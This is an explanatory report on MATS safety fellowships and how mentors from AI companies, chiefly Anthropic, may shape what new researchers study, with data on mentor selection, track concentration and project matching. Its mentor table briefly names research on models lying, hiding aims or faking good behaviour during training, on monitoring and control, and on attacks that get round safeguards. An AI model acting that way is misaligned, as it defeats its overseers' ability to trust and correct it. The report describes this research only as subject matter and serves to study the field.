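# Mentors from AI companies in safety fellowships and their effect on what new researchers study

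## Safety fellowships and the ways a mentor can shape research

A safety fellowship is a funded programme of a few months in which a newcomer does AI safety research under an experienced researcher, the mentor. The research can be in mathematics, experiments on language models, computer security or policy, and the format is similar in each. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), for example, describes fellows who spent January to April on governance projects "under expert guidance". MATS, an independent non-profit that began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, runs a larger fellowship that covers most of the field. Many of its mentors work at frontier developers (labs), the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others come from non-profits, think tanks and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

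MATS is free for fellows, and for its winter 2027 cohort it offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects. Philanthropy covers nearly all of this. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, a closely tied foundation. AI companies appear in the accounts only as donors of computing credits and software access: an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025, and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, plus research grants of unstated value from Thinking Machines. The companies mainly supply people, so if they steer MATS fellows, they don't do it by funding the program.

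MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Fellows manage the rest of their forty-hour week themselves, narrowing down a project, writing a research plan, doing the work and presenting it at a closing symposium. A research manager on the MATS staff also checks in and helps when a project stalls. Mentors vary in "how directive they are", as MATS warns applicants, and in whether they care more about the framing of a question or its technical details.

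Newcomers want that hour because it is hard to get any other way. Senior researchers who can supervise are scarce, and organisations that lack them hire only people who need little supervision, according to 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Beginners therefore can't get a job without the experience that a job would give them. A fellowship provides that experience to a few people at a time.

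### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS began with a single mentor. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week paid trial with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who supplied the reading list, chose the posts that participants would explain and extend, and judged the results. Those who passed would then spend two months on problems from Hubinger's own list. Hubinger has since moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, to Anthropic, where, according to the company, he leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team.

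The call for the next round, in April 2022, listed six mentors: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. SERI wanted to back many different lines of research "to decorrelate failure", so that one mistaken idea would not undermine all the work. It also called the programme "mentor-centered", and preferred that fellows spend their first months on the mentor's line of research before starting their own. These aims were in tension, so variety had to come from the mix of mentors. A later call that year listed SERI's 17 mentors, including Hubinger and Neel Nanda.

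In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. That summer's cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added its first autumn cohort, bringing the total to three a year, and in its winter 2027 call it reported 631 alumni.

### Agendas, taste and convergence

A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or team pursues over time. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, aims to develop a mathematical theory that explains, mechanism by mechanism, why a neural network behaves as it does. MATS organises itself around agendas by using streams, each consisting of a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda and their fellows. Several streams make up a track, which is a broad area such as empirical research or policy.

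Research taste is judgement about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. In its write-up of the interviews, MATS defines it as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and "make good prioritization decisions without constant guidance". For example, a fellow might notice that a model behaves better when its instructions mention an audit. A fellow with taste would first check whether any instruction of the same length has the same effect, rather than risk spending two months on a theory of deception before running that check.

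Agenda convergence happens when a growing share of a field's researchers work on the same few agendas. If 10 of every 100 new researchers take up mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings to explain how it produces its outputs) and three years later 40 of every 100 do, the field has converged, even if every other area also gained researchers. MATS had a related worry about its own portfolio after the winter of 2023–24, when it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorted the projects of four fellowships by theme. A count like that can show concentration at one moment, but someone would have to repeat it over several years to show convergence.

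If one agenda is the best, researchers ought to converge on it. Convergence is a problem if they move for reasons unrelated to the agenda's merits, or if everyone's work then fails together.

### Where influence can enter

The choice of mentors is the first point at which research can be shaped, because fellows can join only the streams that mentors offer. Mentors then choose the fellows. MATS calls this process a "chain of trust" that runs from advisers to mentors to fellows to projects.

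Fellowships sort applicants heavily before mentoring begins. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026. An unsigned analysis of those applications, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, compared the order in which applicants placed AI risks with a reference order. Of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to the reference, 15.1% were later ranked by at least one stream, compared with 3.8% of the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. Most of the gap arose in earlier stages of screening, before the streams drew up their rankings. A companion page, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, describes a scoring rule that cut an applicant's research-skill score by 40% when their experience was far from the topics of the streams they had applied to. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a test of research taste, based on a fictional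 scenario, in which the applicant had to propose hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first.

The fellow then needs a project, and streams differ greatly in how it is chosen. According to the summer 2026 listings, mentors in a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks would assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Mentors in a stream on AI control (methods for keeping a model safe even if it tries to misbehave) offered several projects and welcomed other ideas. In a theory stream, mentor and fellow would discuss what interested each of them and settle on a topic by the second week.

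Weekly feedback probably shapes fellows' research more than you would expect from the hours it takes. A mentor can redirect a week of work by saying "that result is boring, but this odd one isn't." Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. If fellows pick up their mentors' research taste, they most likely do so through this feedback, which would leave less of a trace than a project title does.

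Access to models and computing limits which questions a fellow can study. A MATS budget pays for a lot of work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, study and modify. The strongest models are closed, and outsiders can mostly only send them prompts and read the replies. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. The article also says that access varies within companies, and that some employees report having little more than academics do. A fellow whose mentor works at an AI company therefore may not get special access.

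Finally, a mentor can shape research by affecting what happens to fellows when the programme ends. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and the decision depends partly on the mentor's endorsement. Employers in the MATS interviews gave more weight to a reference from someone they trusted who had worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications. They also mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas, although a majority of the technical organisations expected that to change within two years. Mentors also rate fellows, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same unsigned analysis, lists "mission alignment" among the things they rate. A fellow who knows this has some reason to stay close to the mentor's interests, even if the mentor never asks for it.

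### Three explanations for shared interests

If a survey found that fellows with lab mentors tend to study what labs study, the mentors' influence would be only one of three possible explanations. The first is transmission, in which the mentor changes a fellow's interests or methods. The second is selection, in which mentors and fellows who already shared interests chose each other. The third is a common cause, in which something outside the pair, such as a new funding stream or a striking result, influenced both. Coefficient Giving is a good candidate for a common cause because a shift in its views could affect several programmes at once. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also gave $2.3 million to ERA, which runs other AI fellowships.

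The explanations predict different things.

| | Before the programme | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Fellows are no closer to their mentor's agenda than similar applicants who went elsewhere | Fellows move towards their own mentor's agenda, and further under closer supervision | The change outlasts the mentor's support; similar applicants who missed out don't show it |
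| Selection | Fellows already share the mentor's interests when they apply | Little changes | Fellows carry on as before, and so do like-minded applicants whom the mentor turned down |
| Common cause | Interests shift among fellows, mentors and outsiders when the money or evidence arrives | Fellows move in step with people outside the programme, whoever their mentor is | Interests follow the money or evidence, even away from the mentor's agenda |

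Recording what fellows care about on the first day and again on the last helps to show a mentor's influence, but it can mislead. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee does so later. Anyone who measured them at intervals would think Pat had influenced Lee, when the injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain. The same mistake is possible in a fellowship. Someone who is already drifting towards interpretability may apply to an interpretability mentor, still list another topic on the first day, and finish as an interpretability researcher, but they might have become one anyway. Ogburn's second example involves a common cause, with two students gaining weight at different speeds after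 fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and gym in their neighbourhood.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty with the old parental question, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both on a bridge that is falling down. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unmeasured trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave, observation alone cannot separate influence from selection without strong assumptions. To separate them, researchers must measure the traits that drive either the pairing or the behaviour, or intervene.

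Random assignment gives the cleanest evidence of a mentor's influence because it rules out selection as an explanation. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students either an entrepreneur or a non-entrepreneur as a mentor. Students with entrepreneur mentors became more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. The study shows that a mentor can change a career, but it provides little evidence about research agendas. MATS does nearly the opposite of random assignment, since mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS uses both lists to match them.

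Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) point out in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* that people choose each other for a few traits and encounter the rest without having chosen them. A fellow may choose a mentor for interpretability and learn only later what that mentor thinks about working at a lab, or about which risks are urgent. If fellows' views on those matters then shift, selection is a weaker explanation than it is for the topic they signed up for, though a common cause could still be at work.

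### Two readings of lab mentorship

One reading is that lab mentors pass on company priorities, which can happen without anyone intending it. Lab researchers have learned what makes a good problem inside a business, working among questions that the business finds useful and is willing to see published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and posts "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A mentor who has learned to avoid certain projects may never propose them, and the fellow then won't know they were missing. If the fellow also starts on the mentor's agenda and later needs the mentor's reference, company priorities could spread well beyond the company's own employees. Mentors also have ordinary reasons to recruit help. In MATS's review of the winter of 2023–24, "advancing my particular projects" was among the benefits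 mentors named most often.

On the other reading, lab mentors give newcomers opportunities they would not otherwise have. The 2022 call for MATS argued that many capable people were held back by ordinary obstacles, such as having no contacts, no peers to talk to or no savings, and that one-to-one work with a mentor was the fastest way to learn. Labs employ many of the people who can offer this mentoring. Labs also encounter problems early. According to MATS's interviews, nobody outside a frontier lab can study how to build protections into live products without making them worse at everything else. Newcomers can take what they learn to a university, a non-profit or a government institute, and may use it to criticise the lab.

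Both readings can be true of the same fellow, and both are consistent with the fellow ending up on the mentor's agenda. They differ on what the fellow would have done otherwise. If the fellow would have pursued an independent project on a neglected question, with competent supervision from someone else, the lab mentor may have narrowed the field's research. If the alternative was a job outside AI safety, the field has gained a researcher, even if that person spends the first year on someone else's problem.

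## How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS turns away many of the researchers who apply to mentor. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied, and together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS had room for 80 fellows. It then explained publicly how it had chosen among the applicants, so this cohort gives an unusually clear view of who influences what newcomers can study.

### From 87 applicants to 77 fellows

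MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on a "chain of trust" that runs from advisors to projects. They pick the advisors and oversee every later step. In practice, the advisors rated the mentors and MATS made the final decision.

Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited everyone left on it. Twelve were available. They came from safety non-profits, safety teams at labs, policy think tanks and organisations that fund AI safety. Most covered several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and six on some kind of interpretability. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

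Each prospective mentor described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they could take. The advisors mostly rated applicants in fields they knew. They scored each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and noted how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.

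MATS chose mentors mainly by their average score, allowing for the advisors' confidence and conflicts. It generally accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset biases it suspected in its own panel. It paid special attention to the specialists' scores for neglected areas.

Averaging advisors' scores favours agendas that nobody dislikes. An applicant who gets a 7 from all four advisors is accepted, but one who gets two 10s and two 3s averages 6.5 and is accepted only if MATS decides that the cohort should include something different. Unusual agendas probably split opinion like this more often, so their chances depend heavily on how MATS uses its discretion over averages between 5 and 7.

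Advisors' ratings and recommendations also determined how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, MATS also used ratings from its research managers and from earlier fellows. It accepted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than they were offered, so MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows.

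### Who the advisors were

At first MATS published only statistics about its advisors, such as how many worked in each field. A commenter objected that readers learned very little from knowing someone had "worked at a scaling lab", and said MATS should name the advisors so that somebody would be accountable. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify them without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be frank without fearing reprisals and everyone relies on the integrity of the editors, in this case MATS and its main funders. The commenter answered that peer review had not been anonymous for most of its history, and suggested that advisors could volunteer to be named.

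MATS later named ten of the twelve; the other two asked not to be named. Two of the ten worked at frontier developers: Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. Buck Shlegeris ran Redwood Research and Adam Gleave ran FAR.AI, both non-profits that do technical safety research. Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey were at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Lawrence Chan was at METR, which measures what models can do on their own. Lewis Hammond was at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Michael Aird was at the think tank RAND. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, MATS's largest donor.

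Even if both unnamed advisors were lab employees, labs would have held only four of the twelve seats. That is too few to control the selection, though a single advisor could matter a lot to an applicant with only four reviewers. The commenter's objection still has some force because MATS published the names but not the ratings, so outsiders can't check whether lab advisors scored lab applicants higher than other advisors did.

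Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest. MATS says, for example, that it ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, which was necessary because several of them also mentor for MATS. A rule like this can't do much about shared taste, because an advisor who likes a stranger's proposal for its resemblance to their own team's work has no conflict to declare.

The same ten people advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which 115 people applied to mentor. MATS added five more advisors, mostly from agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and governance. Of the first twelve advisors, only one had worked on agent foundations and two on cooperation between AI systems, though four had worked on governance.

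Some of the people in this system are former MATS fellows. Hobbhahn was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in the winter of 2022–23, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in the summer of 2023, then joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS fellows. If mentors do pass on research taste, their former fellows can pass it on again when they supervise or vet others.

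### The winter when interpretability dominated

MATS adopted its panel of advisors after the winter 2023–24 cohort, for which its own executives had chosen the mentors. MATS described their aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that could pay off even if some agendas failed. The executives asked what trusted experts thought of each person's agenda, how much the field would learn from exploring it, and how the choice would shape ideas and talent in the field as a whole. The cohort had about 60 fellows, equal to about 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers MATS estimated were in the field. MATS worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could steer the field by accident.

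Interpretability featured in 52% of that cohort's closing presentations, and mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. Interpretability also filled the first day of a two-day symposium. MATS thought this was too much. For the next cohort, it planned to cut mechanistic interpretability and add work on control, evaluations (which test what models can do or tend to do) and scalable oversight (which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their overseers). It also planned an advisory board and said it would take on governance mentors, having focused on technical research until then.

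A year later, the published counts fit that plan.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

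(The track counts add up to 86 applicants, one fewer than the total MATS gives.)

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Half the advisors worked on interpretability, so if they had favoured their own field, its acceptance rate should have been higher. It is more likely that MATS wanted to rebalance its research areas, although the interpretability applicants may also have been weaker on average. Interpretability mentors then took more fellows each, which partly reversed the rebalancing and left the field with 18% of the mentors but 23% of the fellows.

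### How concentrated was the cohort?

One way to summarise the table is to ask how many equally sized tracks would give the same concentration. Take each track's share of the total, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

N is 5 if all five tracks are the same size and 1 if everyone is in one track. The squares of the fellows' track sizes (24, 18, 17, 10 and 8) add up to 1,353. Dividing that by the square of their total, 77², gives 0.228, so N is 1/0.228, or about 4.4. The same calculation gives about 4.8 for the applicants and 4.7 for the accepted mentors.

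Selection narrowed the spread across tracks only slightly, from 4.8 for applicants to 4.7 for mentors, and one decision could have reversed that change. If MATS had accepted ten oversight and control mentors and seven AI agency mentors, the figure for mentors would have been 4.85. The drop to 4.4 is somewhat larger and came from how fellows were allocated. Governance mentors got 1.3 fellows each, while mentors in the three largest tracks got more than two.

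The published counts rule out MATS having emptied a whole track, but a track can contain many agendas, and MATS could have removed a lot of variety within tracks without changing the counts. Suppose the applicants in every track had split evenly between four agendas, and MATS had then accepted mentors from only one agenda per track. The applicants would have spanned about 19 equally sized agendas and the mentors fewer than five, but the calculation by track would still give 4.8 and 4.7.

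In later cohorts, how varied the research looks depends on the labels used to sort it. MATS has since merged interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control into a single Empirical track, which it defines by method (running experiments on models) and describes as the largest in the programme. Of the 126 offers in the summer of 2026, 107 went to people who had ticked Empirical as one of their tracks, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 of the empirical streams by subject and finds 13 on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else, with one stream counted twice. Even this finer list can't show whether the 11 streams on dangerous capabilities were asking different questions.

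### What fellows and mentors reported

When the winter 2023–24 fellows arrived, MATS asked what they would have been doing without the programme. About 24% said they would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% would have done it with one. Another 21% expected to be working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes. So roughly a third of the cohort would probably have done alignment research anyway, and mentors could have drawn them away from work they would have chosen themselves. Most of the others might not have worked in the field that winter. These answers are hypothetical, and MATS did not break them down by mentors' employers.

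The fellows also rated their own research taste from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the programme. A 1 meant needing a lot of guidance on research direction, a 5 meant noticing when they were stuck without necessarily knowing where to go next, and a 10 meant being ready to lead a team. The average rose by 1.35 points. There was no comparison group, and people who have just spent ten weeks on research may feel more capable even if their judgement has not improved. Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end. MATS suggests that they applied the scale differently the second time, or had learned how little they knew at the start.

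Even if the whole 1.35-point gain was real, it would be weak evidence about whether mentors pass on their preferences, because fellows were rating how well they could steer a project by themselves. A fellow who had absorbed all of the mentor's preferences could have gained as much as one who had learned to argue against them. Another answer in the same survey is more relevant to narrowing. Fellows' ratings of how well they understood the agendas of the major alignment organisations rose by 1.93 points, the biggest gain on any of the four scales. We would expect a smaller gain if fellows came to see the field only through their mentor's agenda.

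Mentors also scored the fellows, giving them an average of 7.2 out of 10 for taste halfway through. MATS (2026) found in later cohorts that mentors' scores for supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together, with one general factor explaining 60–70% of the variation, so a high score for taste may mostly mean that the mentor thought well of the fellow.

Of the mentors who answered, 74% said that mentoring took time from the projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no time for during the programme. Nearly all (95%) said that an extra fellow would have slowed their own work. Some would have mentored for another programme instead.

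Most mentors had some say over their fellows' projects. Most commonly, mentors would "shape" the project, while some assigned topics or offered a list. Yet far fewer mentors than expected found that MATS had advanced their specific agenda. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors hoping for more than a ten-week programme could deliver. Mentoring would be a slow way for a company to get more people working on its research.

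The benefits to an agenda can arrive later, though. One mentor credited an earlier cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors", a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Vanessa Kosoy, who mentors on the mathematical theory of agents, got a researcher hired to work on her agenda. Neither effect would show up in a survey at the end of ten weeks. (The same review started an argument in 2024 about fellows' interest in careers at labs.)

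### Safeguards against deference

Critics of fast-growing safety programmes worried in 2023 that newcomers would adopt their mentors' views without examining them. MATS took the concern seriously and listed its responses. It tells fellows to "download but don't defer", which means learning how the mentor sees the problem and then judging it for themselves. Fellows usually share an office with their stream, but MATS tries to split streams up for housing and discussion groups, so someone who spends the day with interpretability researchers might live with a theorist. It also invites seminar speakers who disagree with each other and lets fellows change mentors, which several have done when their interests diverged.

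Fellows also have to write a research plan that names the danger they want to reduce, explains how the project would reduce it, and describes the planned work. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS paid alumni to grade these plans and allotted 60 of the 100 points to the danger and the reasoning about how to address it. A fellow therefore had to justify the project to someone other than the mentor who had proposed or approved it.

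Research managers can also help. MATS has acknowledged that fellows sometimes hide problems from their mentors because mentors evaluate them, and a weekly meeting with a research manager gives fellows someone else to raise doubts with. One fellow valued a perspective on the work that was "*not* your mentor". But the manager's main job is to keep the project moving, and managers pass much of what they hear on to the mentor, with the fellow's consent.

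For the winter of 2023–24, MATS designed a seven-week series of discussion groups on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI labs are doing. The median fellow went to four of the seven sessions, and more than half the cohort wanted fewer. One fellow complained that the sessions and reading took up half a day just as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in. That makes sense for busy fellows, but the people who most need to hear other views may be the least likely to sign up.

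Contact with peers is probably the strongest of these protections because it happens anyway. Fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors, who spent a median of two hours a week with each fellow. Only 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest named the other fellows. But all these protections begin after a fellow has joined a stream. They may change what the fellow believes about AI risk, but they usually won't change what the fellow works on.

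### What changed by 2026

In earlier cohorts, each mentor screened their own applicants, often with questions that only a person close to the agenda could answer well. In the winter of 2023–24, David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could find out about a model's training data from its outputs alone. With questions like these, mentors select fellows who already think about the same things they do.

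For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against a common rubric. For the Empirical track, research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the streams. By winter 2027, MATS was also giving empirical applicants one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to a stream.

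Central review takes some of the selection away from mentors, and it can affect some streams more than others. Maths counts for a fifth of the technical execution score and 7% of the total. Yet among applicants who reached the streams, maths was the best predictor of whether an interpretability stream would rank them, and it made almost no difference to streams on dangerous capabilities. An applicant who is very good at the mathematical side of interpretability could therefore be rejected before any interpretability mentor had considered them. In its own analysis, MATS called the common score a compromise and suggested giving streams separate advisory scores.

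Mentors still made the final decision on applicants who got through. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared applicants' central scores with how 25 streams ranked them. The correlation ran from +0.88 for Roger Grosse's stream to −0.60 for Arthur Conmy's, which tended to rank applicants with higher central scores lower. Most streams ranked fewer than a dozen people, so the individual figures are rough, but together they suggest that mentors still used their own criteria.

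Fellows didn't always get the mentor they most wanted. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 37% joined their first-choice stream, 61% joined one of their top three, and another 22% joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. This last group could help separate transmission from selection. If they ended up as committed to the mentor's agenda as fellows who had ranked that mentor first, prior interest would be a weaker explanation for that commitment. The comparison would not be equivalent to random assignment, since the streams still chose these fellows, but MATS already holds most of the data for it.

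The range of research has grown as well. MATS offered seven tracks for autumn 2026: Empirical; Theory; Strategy and Forecasting; Policy and Governance; Systems Security; Biosecurity; and Founding and Field-Building. The last two were new. A biosecurity fellow might study how to stockpile protective equipment against an engineered pathogen, and a founding fellow might set up a new organisation. Most of this work does not naturally belong in labs, so the new tracks should bring in mentors from elsewhere. That could lower the labs' share of all MATS mentors without changing their share in the Empirical track, where most fellows have been.

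### How many mentors work at labs?

MATS's latest public list of mentors doesn't allow a full count by employer. A version of the MATS mentor page from before the autumn 2026 cohort began on 28 September has biographies of ten people, while the summer 2026 cohort had about 100 mentors. None of the ten works at a frontier developer. Three work at Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, and the others are at places such as METR, the University of Oxford and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Many of the ten specialise in biosecurity, so they are not a representative sample.

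Other pages give a minimum count. MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for the company's stream, lists 11 mentors, all labelled as Anthropic employees. MATS's *Roger Grosse* adds a twelfth, who had a separate stream in the summer of 2026. If all twelve mentored that summer, Anthropic alone supplied about one in eight mentors. Such counts need a rule for people with more than one affiliation. Grosse's entry gives his employer as Anthropic and his title as Associate Professor, so he counts as an Anthropic mentor if people are classified by the organisation named first, but he could also be counted as an academic. Sam Bowman, in the Anthropic stream, is also an academic, on leave from New York University.

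In July 2025, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* gave an older, longer list of 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026, without their employers. Matching those names against the employers on MATS's other pages gives six people at Anthropic (Benton, Grosse, Marks, McAleer, Panickssery and Perez) and one at Google DeepMind (Nanda), or 15% of the list. That share is certainly too low, because those pages leave out, for example, Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong, two mentors on the list who worked at Google DeepMind. The employer information also dates from after the list came out, and people in this field change jobs often.

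MATS is open about its ties to labs. Its call for winter 2027 applicants names five organisations that mentors come from, and the first three are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These names probably attract people who already want to work on what labs work on, before any advisor or mentor has made a choice. MATS could easily add a table for each cohort with every mentor's main employer, track and number of fellows. The number of fellows matters because a lab mentor with six fellows has more reach than three academics with one each.

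## The joint MATS stream and Anthropic's project pitches

For summer 2026, MATS put many of its lab mentors into one large stream, which it called the "megastream". Applicants filled in one application for all of these mentors and could name the ones they most wanted to work with. They didn't apply for a particular project. At the start of the programme, Anthropic ran a session where researchers pitched project ideas to the fellows.

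MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page lists 13 mentors, all with Anthropic as their employer. Two of them, Stephen McAleer and Milad Nasr, used to work at OpenAI, which may explain why the stream's name includes that company. Eleven of the 13 also appear on MATS's page for the Anthropic stream. The other two are Nasr and Scott Emmons, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Including them raises the count of MATS mentors now at Anthropic from 12 to 14, though either may have joined the company after that summer.

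### From pitch to project

MATS told applicants that dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other safety organisations pitch projects at the session, and that fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then get about a week to try ideas before submitting their preferences. The stream assigns projects starting in the second week, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. A fellow's own project would presumably still need a researcher willing to supervise it.

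The primary mentor is the main decision-maker at a project's key milestones and the first person a fellow goes to for advice. Fellows therefore have most of their influence in the first week. A fellow who decides in week six that a different question matters more needs the primary mentor's agreement to change course. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors, and some get just as involved as the primary mentor.

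The trial week gives newcomers a rare chance to test a senior person's idea before committing to it. It also favours ideas that can be tested quickly. In a week, a fellow can send a few hundred prompts to a model and see whether some odd behaviour shows up, but can't find out whether a new way of training models from scratch makes them safer. The programme's limits favour the same kind of project, since *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered fellows 12 weeks and a computing budget of $12,000. The megastream also selects people suited to this work by asking for someone who can "run a lot of experiments quickly".

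Some MATS fellows have had to come up with their own projects instead. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes an early cohort in which Garrett, Chu and Johannes worked under the theorist John Wentworth. They spent their first week choosing a project, and the first day thinking only about how to come up with good ones. They decided to look for a general method for making vague concepts, such as roundness, mathematically precise. Research taste includes both inventing questions, as these fellows had to do, and judging them. Megastream fellows get more practice at judging, because in the pitch session they mostly evaluate questions that other people have invented.

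### What the mentors want to find out

The mentors' descriptions of their work fall into roughly five questions. Several mentors could go in more than one row.

| Question | Mentors | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model lying or hiding its aims? | Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey, Trenton Bricken | Marks looks for lies both inside models and by interrogating them; Lindsey studies the internal basis of things like personas and introspection; Bricken is getting Claude to audit for misalignment automatically |
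| How can people supervise a model that they can't trust or can't check? | Joe Benton, Scott Emmons, Stephen McAleer, Fabien Roger | Benton works on scalable oversight; Emmons on monitoring a model's written reasoning; McAleer on monitoring coding agents; Roger on control and on models that fake good behaviour during training |
| How might attackers break a model's protections or misuse it? | Ethan Perez, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr | Perez leads a team on robustness and control; Carlini attacks machine-learning systems; Nasr studies how language models affect computer security |
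| What training produces good behaviour in new situations? | Sara Price | Price works on training methods that generalise reliably |
| Might a model's own welfare matter? | Kyle Fish, Sam Bowman | Fish leads Anthropic's work on model welfare; Bowman leads a group on alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation |

The mentors' research areas overlap considerably. MATS lists "misalignment science", the study of how models come to behave in ways their developers didn't intend, for 11 of the 13 mentors. It lists control and monitoring for ten, and nine have both. Only three have interpretability, two have welfare, and one, Emmons, has agent foundations.

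Some of this overlap is practical. Testing a monitor requires a model that misbehaves, so people who build monitors can use the "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw) that others build. The mentors differ over what counts as good evidence. Marks and Lindsey want to look at what happens inside a model, while Carlini mostly wants to know whether he can break it.

The mentors' methods are more alike than their research questions. Almost all of them run experiments on language models, and none lists regulation or the conduct of AI companies as an interest. A fellow who wanted to study whether Anthropic should train its next model would have to apply to another part of MATS. This focus is reasonable for an empirical stream, but it excludes some questions that would be awkward for Anthropic.

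Much of this work is directly useful to Anthropic. Lindsey's team, for example, audits the models the company sells. But others can use the results too. OpenAI, Amazon and government institutes in the US and UK now use StrongREJECT, which Emmons developed to test how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards.

### How a mentor's interest became a paper

The most instructive example is a 2023 project on debate. It predates the megastream, so it shows how lab mentors and fellows worked together but not how the pitch session works. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems that are more knowledgeable than we are. Two systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a less capable judge picks a winner. The hope is that the judge can then recognise a truth it couldn't have found alone.

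Perez had been interested in this for years. In 2019 he and others published a paper in which models picked out passages of a text to support rival answers. Later, as an intern at DeepMind, he worked with Irving to collect hard questions for testing methods like debate. Bowman had co-written three studies in which humans debated, one of them with Perez, and two found that short debates didn't help.

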